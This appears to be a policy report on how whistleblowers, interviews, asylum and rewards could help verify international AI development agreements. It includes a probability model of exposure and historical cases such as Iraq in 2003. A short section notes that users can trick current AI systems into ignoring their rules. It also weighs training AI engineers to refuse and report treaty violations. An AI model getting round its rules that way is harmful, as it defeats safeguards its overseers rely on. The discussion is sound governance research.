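State laws only partly address dangers that are legal, the problem raised in the 2024 letter. New York covers them if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific, and California covers them for some staff if the possible harm is enormous. Neither fits a researcher who worries that the whole industry is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, partly because, he said, the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He explained this in a public thread on X, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He was warning about AI in general and did not accuse Anthropic of a particular violation, so an Attorney General would have had nothing to investigate. The thread still added to the pressure on Congress to act, so for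 this kind of concern, freedom to speak in public is more useful than a confidential hotline.

SB 53's omission of contractors is a larger gap for verification, because contractors often run the tests and the data centres. The law restrains a developer only in how it treats its own employees. If an engineer at Anthropic's testing partner had reported the open internet connection to the state, California's general law could have protected her from retaliation by her employer. It would not have stopped Anthropic from moving the work to another company, which gives the partner a reason to discourage such reports.

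Classified work falls outside most of the new rules. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Luskin objects that lawful activity can be very dangerous, citing the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were legal and harmed many people's health. The federal bill would protect only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so it would not help someone who gave classified information to a person without clearance. The EU directive does not change national rules on classified information. An engineer on a secret government project would still have to rely on the inspectors general, whose limits the wiretapping programme exposed.

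The most important omission for an international agreement is protection for reports to its inspectors. Suppose that an engineer at a private American company made the same discovery as Lin in Shanghai, that chips declared idle were training a model. If an American law required the declaration, she could safely report the false one to a federal agency, but not to the treaty's inspectors. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation, but it does not mention foreign or international officials. If she told the inspectors, she would not face a prison sentence like Lin's, but her employer could fire her and sue her for breach of confidence. If she told only the federal agency, her report would reach the other parties to the agreement only if her own government chose to pass it on.

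## How would insider reporting work under an international AI agreement?

No current whistleblower law names a treaty's inspectors as people an AI employee may report to, so an agreement would have to create that route. In the most detailed plan, by Baker and colleagues, the inspected state would regularly send staff to a building the verifier controls, where any of them could privately report a violation without standing out. Other proposals add legal protection and interviews. All of these measures depend on the inspected state's cooperation, and a cheating government can try to keep the people who know about the violation away from the inspectors.

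### Who would know about a violation?

Baker and colleagues have in mind work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They list the people who would have information about each way of breaking the rules:

| Violation | People who would know something |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a declared project, such as a faked safety test | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who ordered the deception; anyone who tricked the monitoring equipment |
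| Secret use of a known data centre | The same kinds of people, plus staff who run the data centre's computers |
| Secret chips or a secret data centre | The same kinds of people, plus builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

A hidden data centre involves many people who have never trained a model, whereas a few engineers might be able to fake a test result. Tampering with the monitoring would involve still more accomplices. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because such changes go through several layers of approval. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could identify most of the leading ones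 and give each a chance to report.

Baker and colleagues counted the names in developers' own papers to estimate roughly how many people a large AI project involves. Scher and colleagues did the same for some later models. The first three rows of the table come from Baker and colleagues, and the rest come from Scher and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | Contributors named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 |
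| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

These lists probably miss many people who could notice a violation, including builders, maintenance workers, suppliers' employees and staff who turn models into products. For example, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division in its paper for help with the infrastructure, but apparently does not name the division's staff.

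A covert project could also manage with fewer people than the lists suggest. Only 85 of the 287 GPT-4 contributors were "core contributors", and Scher and colleagues cite an Amazon research head who would entrust the budget for building a leading model to fewer than 150 people in the world. The three Chinese lists are also much shorter than the American ones. Developers decide whom to credit, so this may not reflect much difference in team size. If Chinese teams are smaller, a covert Chinese project would have fewer potential whistleblowers, and they would face harsher penalties.

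### A visit to the verifier's building

Encryption protects a message on its way to the inspectors, but it does not help an employee whose screen is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to meet inspectors in person. Under their plan, Lin, the fictional Shanghai engineer who found supposedly idle chips training a model, would have an ordinary reason to be in the same room as an inspector.

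The agreement would require Lin's company to send relevant employees periodically to a small nearby office that the verifier has secured against surveillance. Lin would have to go whether or not she had anything to report. Her meeting would last as long as everyone else's, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by timing the visits.

During the visit, Lin would also check what her company had declared about her own work. This step matters most for people who don't know anything is wrong. Suppose Lin has never heard of the secret run but knows her project used 2,000 chips in March. If the company has declared 10,000 chips for the project to hide the other run, she can expose the lie by saying the number is wrong. Beri and Baker found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in their sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. People who know only part of what happened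 seem to come forward much less often, at least in well-known cases, and checking declarations gives them a way to help.

The company's declarations could contain trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest showing them on an ordinary personal computer under joint supervision:

1. The company loads the relevant claims, such as its training code and how it divided its chips between projects.
2. Lin reads the parts related to her work. A company representative and an inspector are both in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
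3. The inspector takes a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered them. This confirms that the company has not shown Lin an honest declaration and given the verifier a false one.

If something does not match, Lin can say so when she speaks to the inspector in private.

The company and the verifier would agree in advance on what employees may disclose and which questions inspectors may ask. Lin could describe a suspected violation in general terms and suggest what to investigate, but she could not hand over models, data or code. The company could ask employees whether an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets, but this safeguard is risky because the company could easily go on to ask what they had told the inspector.

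Who goes on these visits is just as important as what happens there. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have about 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues would send mainly the most relevant ones. Suppose that a company has 1,000 relevant employees, of whom 20 know about a violation, and that the verifier chooses 100 of the 1,000 at random (all invented numbers). The chance that at least one of the 20 gets a private meeting is roughly

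$$1-(1-0.1)^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

If the company chooses instead, it can leave out all 20, reducing the chance to zero. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to test the company's list. The verifier could look up researchers' publications and social media, check that visitors know what their jobs require, and compare the number of people in each role with the usual number. An impostor sent by the company could also report the deception.

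The visits hide who made a report better than they hide its contents. If inspectors arrive at the right data centre a week after Lin's visit, her government will look for people who knew about the run and had recently met an inspector. There might be only a dozen such people, even if hundreds of employees had visited. Taiwanese intelligence could have identified Chang in much the same way, from how specific his information was. The verifier could delay its response or hide it among routine inspections, but a delay gives the covert project more time.

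### What the draft agreement promises

Baker and colleagues describe procedures, while Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted treaty text. Article X of their draft would protect anyone, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It would also protect family members and close associates who are at risk. Governments could not fire, prosecute or imprison these people or restrict their movement, and contracts forbidding them to report would be void. An international technical body would run confidential reporting channels that allow anonymity, and governments would have to offer asylum. Punishing a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement and could lead to sanctions.

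The clause would fill the main gap in the American laws. It would change much more in China, where officials could no longer use secrecy laws or exit bans against people who made these reports. Scher and colleagues included it because nuclear safeguards encourage people to report but do nothing to protect informants from their own governments. They also expect whistleblowers to be useful where foreign intelligence services struggle to gather information, such as inside military facilities.

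However, two other parts of the same article would undermine the promise. The technical body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so Lin's report would go to Beijing. Article X lets officials reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but it does not specify which rule prevails, and the details of a report can identify its author even without a name. The drafters could fix this fairly easily by exempting whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule.

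The other problem is that inspecting a suspect site requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), although no state has ever requested one. Lin's report would still be useful under the draft, because Washington would receive it too. A Chinese veto would look suspicious, and the draft lets other parties act on credible evidence, at first with measures such as sanctions. But such evidence would be less convincing to other governments than a joint inspection.

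*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives whistleblower programmes and interviews its highest feasibility rating and estimates that governments could set them up in less than a year. The estimate assumes the kind of political will that the United States had after the September 11 attacks. The paper describes this as very optimistic and has low confidence in most of its estimates. A high rating means only that there is no major technological obstacle, so a programme could open quickly and still receive no reports.

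Scher lists 28 measures for checking a ban on some kinds of AI research. He puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects and thinks that they and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective. The order reflects an informal judgement of costs and benefits rather than any test. Two of his cheaper measures could support a whistleblower programme:

- At least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that their organisation was not doing or planning any banned research. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent government. It could still make a reluctant accomplice uncomfortable, since it would require an explicit lie.
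- World leaders would declare that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. In 1973 the director of the CIA similarly ordered all staff to report activities outside the agency's charter. This resembles Szilard's idea of a presidential appeal on television, and his doubt that a Soviet audience would believe one may apply to China too.

### Interviews and lie detection

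An interview can expose a violation even when the interviewee is trying to hide it. If inspectors separately ask ten engineers what they worked on in March, hiding it requires all ten to tell the same false story, including details nobody thought to rehearse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, as in their whistleblower programme. This would protect trade secrets but also let a cheating company rehearse its answers.

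The proposals differ on who else should attend the interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral locations and guarantees of the interviewee's safety. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China conduct the interviews, and would let the researcher's home state watch to prevent misconduct. Observers would reassure a government that fears its scientists will be pressured or recruited, but Lin would be very unlikely to report anything in front of a Chinese official. Observed interviews may still catch inconsistencies, so they are worth having, but they can't replace private visits.

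Interviews would be more reliable if inspectors could tell when people were lying. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because they could be abused. Scher includes research on lie detection among his 28 measures and would use lie detectors on researchers and officials who are likely to know about covert projects. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher concedes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

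A positive result on a lie-detection test might be only weak evidence that someone is lying. Suppose inspectors test 5,000 researchers, 50 of whom are hiding something, with a test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people (these numbers are also invented). The test would flag 40 liars and 495 honest researchers, so only about 7% of the people flagged would be lying. Inspectors could question all 535 more closely, but a government could reasonably complain that most of them had done nothing wrong.

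A more reliable lie detector would solve that problem but create a worse one, because closed states could use it too. Their security officers could ask every engineer returning from the verifier's building whether she had reported anything. Baker and colleagues seem to be right on this point, since such a test could make private visits to the verifier nearly useless in the countries where insiders have few other ways to report.

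### Would the plan work in a closed state?

The whistleblower programme could operate without the inspected state's consent, for example through a hotline or an office abroad. But it would lose its strongest parts, which are private visits, checks on declarations and the choice of whom to meet. A government could also agree to all of these and then make them ineffective by questioning employees after each visit or reminding them that their families still live in the country. The verifier cannot control what happens to employees after they leave a building it has secured.

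Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a cheating government could involve only a small group of people, and vet and watch them closely. They are unsure whether training, rewards or a culture that approves of whistleblowing would overcome such a determined effort. The problem is more serious if the project is outside any declared company. The staff of a secret laboratory on a military base would not be on any list of employees to send to the building.

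The verifier might notice where those people had come from. Scher and colleagues would monitor the employment of researchers who had previously worked on banned topics. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so it may be feasible to track a large fraction of them. This resembles Rotblat's register of scientists, but with a legal duty to supply the information. If 40 engineers left declared companies in one year and nobody could say where they worked, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. To avoid this, a careful government would give the engineers plausible jobs on paper or recruit people who were not yet well known.

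Small research projects would be the hardest to find. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the technical innovations in two leading models. The draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored. Practitioners report that ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so a covert team would eventually need more chips, and probably more people. But Scher and colleagues admit that some efforts might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

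The plan looks much better against a company that is cheating without its government's knowledge, because the government has no reason to intimidate the visitors. Against a government's own project, the visits would mainly make cheating more awkward. The government would have to leave out some of its best people or send them to the inspectors with a rehearsed story, and everyone who helped prepare the story could also expose it. It is uncertain whether any of them would, and no government has yet tried a programme like this for AI.

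### When AI systems do the research

All of these methods rely on covert projects needing many people. Baker and colleagues warn that this number could fall as AI systems take over software engineering and research. Scher goes further, arguing that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research themselves. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Inspectors would have one advantage, because monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

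Some people would probably remain. Baker and colleagues mention leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee AI systems. They are less promising whistleblowers than a few hundred engineers, because the leaders may have ordered the violation and the maintenance staff may not know what the chips are doing. Asking employees to check declarations would still help with the second problem, because a technician who replaces cooling pumps does not need to understand AI to report that a hall of supposedly idle computers has been running hot for two months.

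Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they encounter. They concede that people could remove this behaviour or never add it, but point out that those people would then know about the violation and could report it themselves. But there might be very few such people, and a government could choose them for their loyalty.

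*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a related idea, in which countries agree to build AI systems that will not help anyone break a treaty. It estimates that this would take between one and a hundred years, and puts a question mark beside the estimate. Users can still trick current systems into ignoring their rules, and current tests cannot establish how a system will behave when it matters. Getting a system to report violations would be harder than getting it to refuse, because it would also have to recognise a violation from the fragment of work it sees, without raising constant false alarms. It would then need a way to contact the verifier, but in a secret data centre the people hiding the project would control every outside connection.

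## Would asylum, rewards and legal protection bring people forward?

Asylum, money and legal protection would probably bring forward some insiders who can already get abroad, and few of those who cannot. There is little evidence on this. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gets useful tips by paying informants, but these informants mostly report fraud and seldom risk prison. The closest test with a closed state's weapons scientists took place in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, and it ended before any of them had gone abroad.

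### What the early proposals offered

Clark and Sohn left the rules on rewards and asylum to the UN General Assembly, and proposed asylum for informants' families as well. According to Rotblat, Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government pay the informant $1 million tax-free (about $10 million in today's money), and be repaid if the information proved invalid.

Under this scheme, states that keep the treaty pay nothing in the end. But the accused government would learn who had accused it, and would have a strong reason to get the report declared false. An informant in a police state could hardly collect or spend the money.

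Bohn approved of rewards too, and he wanted to outlaw hiding violations so that silence would no longer be legally safe. The ban could backfire, because an engineer who had kept quiet for a year would already be guilty and would have a new reason to stay quiet. A clause forgiving late reporters would fix that. The bigger weakness is that a cheating government would never prosecute anyone for keeping its own secret.

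Rotblat was less enthusiastic about financial rewards. He would have paid an informant's expenses and thought a reward might sometimes help, but he believed people should report out of moral obligation.

Draft AI treaties differ in similar ways. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have each state establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers, so Lin, the fictional Shanghai engineer, would depend on Beijing for protection. Scher and colleagues propose obliging governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit. They left out payment, which they say "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

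### Interviews outside Iraq

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had disarmed. Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present, and take interviewees' families abroad too, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. The inspectors came from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM and was led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

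TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reports that the Council's resolution did not specify how scientists would leave Iraq, where the interviews would take place or how to handle a request for asylum. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum. Britain and the United States had offered to take people, though British sources quoted by the Mail & Guardian suggested there was a problem with neighbouring countries such as Turkey and Jordan.

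Blix accepted the case for interviews abroad, since defectors had been a very important source in the past. *Development of UK strategy and options*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the war, records that he worried about whether inspectors could take people out if the Iraqi government would not allow it. Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* reports that the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defections aggressively, and that some American officials favoured removing experts by force. Blix replied that his team would not abduct anybody and was not "serving as a defection agency". Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, sounded more willing, saying in December that his agency would not hesitate to use its power to interview people abroad if it needed to, according to Dawn's *Inspectors may quiz scientists from Iraq* (2002).

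Accounts differ on whether Iraq would let its weapons scientists be interviewed abroad. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, says that by the end of December 2002 Iraq had agreed to let them leave if they chose to, and had supplied a list of 500 experts. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), dated 10 January, cites a Washington Post report that Iraq had effectively ruled out interviews abroad. Both could be true, because scientists who were officially free to decide would have known that Saddam Hussein's government wanted them to refuse.

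Even private interviews inside Iraq were hard to arrange. By 28 January UNMOVIC had requested 16 and held none, according to the IAEA (2003). One man came to the hotel with an official and would not speak without a witness. UNMOVIC eventually held 14 interviews. Squassoni puts the total number of requests at 38, while the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* puts it at 54.

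Blix and ElBaradei were not preparing to ask scientists to go abroad until March. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the war began a day later. Nobody had gone abroad by then, and nobody is known to have defected from the weapons programmes during the four months of inspections.

Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, thought that 100 US residence permits would have let the earlier inspectors account for Iraq's weapons quickly. He may be right about the early 1990s, when Iraq had a lot to hide. By 2003, scientists speaking freely in Cyprus would mostly have said that the weapons were gone, and American officials might well have disbelieved them. Inspectors never formally invited anyone to leave, so it is unclear how many would have accepted. The episode does show that frightened people may refuse a private conversation even when their government has little left to hide, so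 a refusal is poor evidence of a violation.

### A visa bill that stalled

In 2002, Senator Joseph Biden introduced a bill to let Iraqi weapons scientists settle in the United States. The Senate passed it, but the House of Representatives did not act, so he tried again in January 2003. The *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's banned weapons, had critical and reliable information, and were in danger for providing it.

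Relatives did not count towards the 500. The bill covered spouses, married and unmarried children, parents, and any other relative the attorney general approved. This was sensible. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2002) pointed out that the Iraqi government could punish a person's parents, uncles and cousins, so taking out only a wife and children would leave many potential hostages.

In return, the scientists would have had to tell the US government everything they knew about the programmes. Until they became permanent residents, they would also have given up nearly every right to contest deportation. According to The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*, the Senate passed the bill on 20 March, a day after the attack on Iraq began. The last action LegiList shows is the bill's referral to a House subcommittee on immigration.

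### Visas and rewards that exist now

The United States has several programmes that shelter or pay informants, but Congress designed none of them for reports that a foreign government is breaking an AI treaty.

Since 1994, the United States has offered S visas to foreigners who help American investigators. Each year up to 200 can go to people with information about criminal organisations and up to 50 to people with information about terrorism. Their spouses, children and parents can come too. Beri and Baker suggest giving S visas to AI whistleblowers abroad, for example to uncover violations of export controls. This would suit an employee of a firm that smuggles chips, because a smuggling ring is a criminal organisation. Congress would have to widen the law to cover Lin, because a training run ordered by the Chinese government is not the work of a criminal organisation. The CIA has more freedom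 under a 1949 law, cited by Scher and colleagues, which provides for up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, in the interest of national security or intelligence.

The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme pays for tips, mostly about terrorism. In 2003 it paid $30 million to an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding. It also offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts the financing of North Korea's weapons programmes, which is probably the closest thing to a bounty on a state's covert programme.

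The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in a successful case. It reported awarding $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues, and nearly half went to one person. It has paid people living abroad, including one who received more than $30 million in 2014. Most informants get nothing. In its 2024 financial year the SEC gave awards to 47 people, against roughly 25,000 tips. (The awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so dividing one number by the other gives only a rough idea of the odds.)

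Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive a larger share, because they may be giving up very lucrative careers. But they would keep the reward below the fine. Otherwise an employee and a company could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the profit.

A reward set as a percentage of a fine only works if somebody pays the fine. It could work for a private company that cheats, but an inspectorate has no practical way to fine China or the United States. A treaty would need a fixed prize, paid either from members' contributions or, as Szilard wanted, by the cheating government.

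Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that money leads people to report, though no experiment can reproduce the risk of execution. Studies conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral motives. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of what a large reward would do.

### When is a whistleblower a refugee?

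The 1951 Refugee Convention does not mention whistleblowers. It protects people who are outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion.

Lin would therefore get nothing from it while she was in Shanghai, and walking into a foreign mission would be very risky. Wang Lijun, a former police chief of Chongqing, did this in February 2012. He spent about a day in the American consulate in Chengdu and told diplomats that the wife of the city's Communist Party leader had been involved in the murder of a British businessman. He then left the building and went into the custody of the central authorities. A court sentenced him to 15 years for defection and other crimes. (His information still helped to bring down the party leader.)

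To get asylum abroad, Lin would need to link her fear of persecution to one of the Convention's grounds. Every state punishes people who reveal its secrets, so prosecution alone does not count as persecution. She would have to show that the punishment was excessive or the trial unfair, and that the authorities were punishing her for a political opinion. Some courts accept that exposing official wrongdoing can count as expressing a political opinion. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), which involved a Philippine customs officer who had exposed corrupt colleagues, an American appeals court held that reporting one's supervisors is not always political, but that reporting corrupt government officials may be. A Canadian court reached a similar view that year about Vasily Klinko, who had complained of official corruption in Ukraine.

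Lin's claim would be fairly strong if Beijing had ordered the training run, because she would be opposing government policy. It would be weaker if a company had hidden the run from everyone, but then she would have less to fear from the state. Scher and colleagues think that governments may need to amend or supplement the Convention so that AI whistleblowers clearly qualify.

The Convention also excludes anyone whom there are serious reasons to suspect of a crime against humanity, or of a serious non-political crime committed before arriving in the country of refuge. Lin's copying of company logs to expose a violation would look political, but selling them might not. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. If states did, the insiders who knew most about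 a covert project might be unable to become refugees. The drafters' offer of "humanitarian protection" could still protect them, but an explicit exemption for people who report would be safer.

Refugee law is less helpful to insiders from open states. A trial in an American court, even under the Espionage Act, is hard to describe as persecution. Snowden was stuck at a Moscow airport in June 2013 after Washington cancelled his passport, and he asked about twenty countries for asylum. Several European governments answered that he could apply only on their territory. Russia gave him temporary asylum that August, which is not refugee status, then residence permits, and citizenship in 2022. His only safe place was in a country that was his own government's rival, which made it easier for critics at home to doubt his motives. A treaty that obliged every party to offer asylum might give the next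 American insider a better choice, if Washington's allies honoured it.

### How the tools would change one insider's decision

Suppose that Lin knows that the government ordered the hidden run, and is deciding whether to leave China and report it. Let $c$ be the chance that the authorities catch her on the way out, and $C$ the cost to her of being caught. If she gets out, her report stops the run with probability $q$, and she values stopping it at $V$. She also receives money or other help worth $M$ and bears the cost of exile $E$, which includes the danger of pursuit. $F$ is the harm she expects her relatives to suffer. She goes if

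$$(1-c)(qV + M - E) > cC + F.$$

Suppose the harm from capture is 100 points, $c=0.3$, $q=0.5$, $V=150$, $M=0$, $E=20$ and $F=30$ (all invented numbers). The left side is 38.5 and the right side is 60, so she stays silent. A reward worth 20 points raises the left side to 52.5, which is still too low. If she can bring most of her relatives out, so that $F$ falls to 5, the right side falls to 35 and she goes without any reward. She also goes if inspectors can act on her report quickly enough to raise $q$ to 0.9.

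The result depends on the numbers chosen, and a large enough reward would also lead her to report. But she can only enjoy the money if she escapes, and it doesn't help a father in prison. The table shows which parts of the decision each tool changes.

| Tool | Capture on the way out | Relatives at home | Pursuit abroad | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | No change | Helps those who can leave | Blocks extradition | No change |
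| Resettlement by an intelligence service | Can arrange the journey | Can bring some out | Can hide her | Can say what to bring |
| Cash reward | Can pay for the journey | Little change | Can pay for security | May tempt her to copy more files |
| Legal protection at home | Helps if the state keeps its word | Same | Same | Could make copying legal |
| Inspectors who act on leads | No change | No change | No change | An address may be enough |

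Protecting relatives is the hardest part of bringing people forward. American prosecutors showed that in 2017 people working for the Chinese government brought a former Wuhan official's elderly father to New Jersey to press him to go home. A note later left at the official's house promised that his wife and children would be all right if he returned and served ten years in prison. The official was living in the United States with his immediate family, so moving a wife and children abroad does not remove the pressure.

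Pursuit abroad is frightening but less common. Britain blames Russian agents for killing Alexander Litvinenko, a former security officer, in London in 2006, and for poisoning Sergei Skripal, who had spied for Britain, with Novichok in Salisbury in 2018. Pasechnik, Alibek, Chang and Mirzayanov all settled abroad. Kamel was the only closed-state insider in that group of cases whose own government killed him, and it did so after luring him back. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for whistleblowers who face threats of violence.

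Vanunu smuggled a camera into Dimona to collect proof, but every file Lin copies makes it more likely that the authorities will catch her. She could instead memorise the data centre's address, the power supplier's name and the dates of the run, but that would be enough only if inspectors could visit the site. Beri and Baker's cases suggest that insiders care whether a report will lead to action. Doubt that anyone would act discouraged at least 40% of their whistleblowers, almost as many as the 43% discouraged by fear of retaliation.

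### Would payment bring false reports?

Rewards and asylum could also attract fabricators like Curveball, the Iraqi engineer who made up a story about mobile germ laboratories. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters much less than whether they are believed, since existing offices already sift through thousands of useless ones. A treaty could require inspectors to confirm a report before any reward is paid. Even then, if inspectors wrongly confirmed one false report in a hundred, a $10 million prize would be worth an average of $100,000 to a fabricator. Inspectors would therefore have to be very accurate or be able to punish proven lies.

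The number of false tips would matter more under a treaty than Beri and Baker think it does for domestic offices, because Scher and colleagues' draft treaty permits at most 20 inspections of suspect sites in each country per year. A cheating government could send in plausible false tips, as Rotblat feared, until inspectors had used up their inspections for the year.

A treaty can hold back a reward until someone has checked an informant's story, but it has to offer asylum before then. Curveball wanted to resettle, and the inspectors' proof would have come too late to decide whether he could stay. Biden's bill made an informant's right to stay depend on full cooperation with every request for information, which would give a frightened person a reason to keep producing more information. It would be better to check that Lin worked where she says she did and is in danger, and then protect her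 however useful her report turns out to be.

### Does asylum amount to recruitment?

Biden praised Iraqis with "the courage to betray" Saddam's weapons programmes, according to The Scientist. A rival government would describe a recruit this way, and Beijing would probably see an American visa for Lin as recruitment. The bill also favoured the US, since an applicant had to be willing to inform the US government, but it was enough that she "may be willing" to inform UN inspectors. American officials recognised the problem. They urged the UN to assemble arms specialists from around the world for the interviews so that the plan would not look like a CIA operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*.

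The objection is serious, and it applies to both sides. If China offered ten million dollars and a house in Shanghai to any American engineer who reported a secret project, Washington would call it espionage. An AI treaty could make the offer less one-sided by having the international agency pay rewards and by settling whistleblowers in countries that are not close to either power. Those countries would have to agree, and Cyprus's refusal in 2002 suggests that some would be unwilling. They would also have the difficult task of keeping their own intelligence services away from the whistleblowers.

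### When the state refuses exit

Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid governments to restrict a whistleblower's movement, but a cheating government can refuse a passport and give another reason. Treating every refusal as a sign of guilt would be unfair, because states keep people at home for many reasons, and Iraqi scientists avoided inspectors even when there was little to hide. Asylum is therefore most useful to people who are already abroad for work or on holiday, as Pasechnik was in Paris.

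A government can remove even that chance by barring everyone on a covert project, and their families, from leaving the country. But talented engineers who can work elsewhere may refuse a job that ends foreign travel for years, and those who accept will know before they start that the work is sensitive. As offers from abroad become more attractive, the government has to confine more people.

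## How likely are insiders to expose a covert programme?

Past secret programmes suggest that if 500 people knew about a covert project for two years, the chance that one of them would expose it would be around 20% in an open state and 2–3% in a closed one. Both estimates are very rough because they rest on a handful of cases and change a lot depending on how many people one counts as knowing the secret. The arithmetic is simple, though, and it shows which unknowns a verifier should worry about.

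### A formula for exposure

Let $r$ be the reporting rate, the chance that one person who knows about the programme exposes it in a given year. Over a short stretch of $\Delta$ years, that person stays quiet with probability $1-r\Delta$. A period of $t$ years contains $t/\Delta$ such stretches, so the person stays quiet throughout with probability $(1-r\Delta)^{t/\Delta}$, which approaches $e^{-rt}$ as the stretches get shorter. If $N$ people know the secret and each decides independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is $e^{-rNt}$. The chance that at least one speaks is therefore

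$$P = 1-e^{-rNt}.$$

The product $Nt$ is the number of person-years, each being one person holding the secret for one year. Five hundred people over two years make 1,000 person-years, as do 1,000 people over one year, so the formula gives both the same chance of exposure. That chance is 63% if one person in 1,000 speaks each year, 9.5% if one in 10,000 does, and 1% if one in 100,000 does.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, that the rate stays constant, that everyone counted knows what is going on and that one report is enough. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some of the errors are large. The last assumption is optimistic, since two senators had Ellsberg's study and did nothing with it.

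If a project takes eighteen months and other governments need six months to respond, a report is useful only if it comes in the first twelve. If one in 1,000 insiders reports the project each year, the chance that at least one of 500 does so is 53% over the whole project but 39% over the first twelve months.

### What silence tells a verifier

A verifier usually hears nothing, and has to decide how reassuring that is. Let $s$ be the probability it gave to a covert programme beforehand. If there is no programme, nobody reports one (ignoring false reports for now). If there is one, silence still has probability $e^{-rNt}$. By Bayes' rule, the verifier should now believe in the programme with probability

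$$\frac{s\,e^{-rNt}}{s\,e^{-rNt}+(1-s)}.$$

The table applies this to a verifier that began with a 20% suspicion of a 500-person programme and then heard nothing for two years.

| Reporting rate | Chance of a report if the programme exists | Suspicion after two years of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 8.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 19.8% |

Suppose that insiders speak at the first rate in an open state and at the last rate in a closed one, and that both states are honest. After two years without a report, the closed state can cut its suspicion of the open one by more than half, while the open state has learned almost nothing and its suspicion is still at 20%. This also hurts the honest closed state, because it cannot earn trust through the silence of people who would not dare to speak.

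The result depends on how far apart the two rates really are and on whether the open state's rate is close to one in 1,000.

### Grimes's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure the rate at which insiders expose secrets comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would have been exposed long ago. He assumed that three American scandals exposed by insiders had each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time they did, and calculated the rate from that.

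| Case | People | Years before exposure | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
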